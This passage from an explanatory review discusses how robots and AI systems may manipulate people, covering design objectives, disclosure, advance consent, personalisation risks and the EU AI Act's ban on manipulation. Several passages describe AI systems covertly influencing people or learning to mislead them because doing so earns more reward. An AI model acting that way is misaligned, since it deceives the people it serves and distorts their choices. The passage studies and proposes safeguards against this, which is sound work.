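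ParetoUD would be hard to apply to a robot on a road. The definition requires a policy of doing nothing, and a car that does nothing in traffic is still an obstacle. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be difficult to define. They also assume that the designer knows every version of the person's preferences and how each action changes them. Their deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

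### Telling people about the influence

If manipulation is wrong largely because it is covert, designers could have the robot disclose what it is doing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* takes this approach with chatbots, presenting an interface that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation. It measures how far people's beliefs shift to find out whether disclosure counteracts the influence. A car might similarly display a sign on its rear window saying that it is slowing traffic for roadworks ahead.

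How openness affects a robot's influence probably depends on whether the person benefits from going along. The talking robot in Oudah and colleagues' experiments got more cooperation when it announced its plans, and both players gained from cooperating. But drivers learned to get past Mun and colleagues' car when it made its intentions clear, although that car was also quick to give way. A designer could therefore ask whether an influence would still work if people knew about it. If not, it probably relies on keeping them ignorant. A designer who asked only this would miss coercion, though, because a car that blocks the road still works when people know what it is doing.

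People could also say in advance how they want a robot to influence them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking social media users how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking people after a change whether they approve of it. Asking in advance protects against a robot that changes people until they approve. But companies may not want to respect the answers, and a robot on a public road has nobody to ask in advance.

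*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to individual users, traces intentional manipulation to the design stage, when developers make engagement or compliance part of the robot's objective. A review of the objective could detect this before anyone uses the robot. Unintentional manipulation emerges later, from what the robot learns about a person and how it uses that information. The risk is greatest in long-term interaction because the effects accumulate. Besides reviewing the objective before release, someone would therefore have to keep checking how the people around the robot were changing.

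### What the law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. It covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. For the ban to apply, the technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

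The ban could apply to a physical robot, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems whose outputs influence physical environments. But most of the influence in the experiments would fall well short of what the ban covers. A driver who arrives a little later has not suffered significant harm, and a car that openly blocks a lane may not be using a manipulative or deceptive technique. The ban would be more likely to apply if a care robot misled a patient about its abilities and the patient was injured as a result.

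The word "purposefully" is hard to apply when a robot has learned to influence people without anyone asking it to. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act was final, proposes interpreting the word using tests of incentive, intent and covertness. Intent would then mean a systematic pattern of behaviour that brings about an outcome, rather than something that happens by chance. On this reading, a robot that reliably misled people because doing so earned it more reward could fall under the ban even if its designers never meant it to mislead anyone. A court that considered what the designers intended might reach the opposite conclusion.
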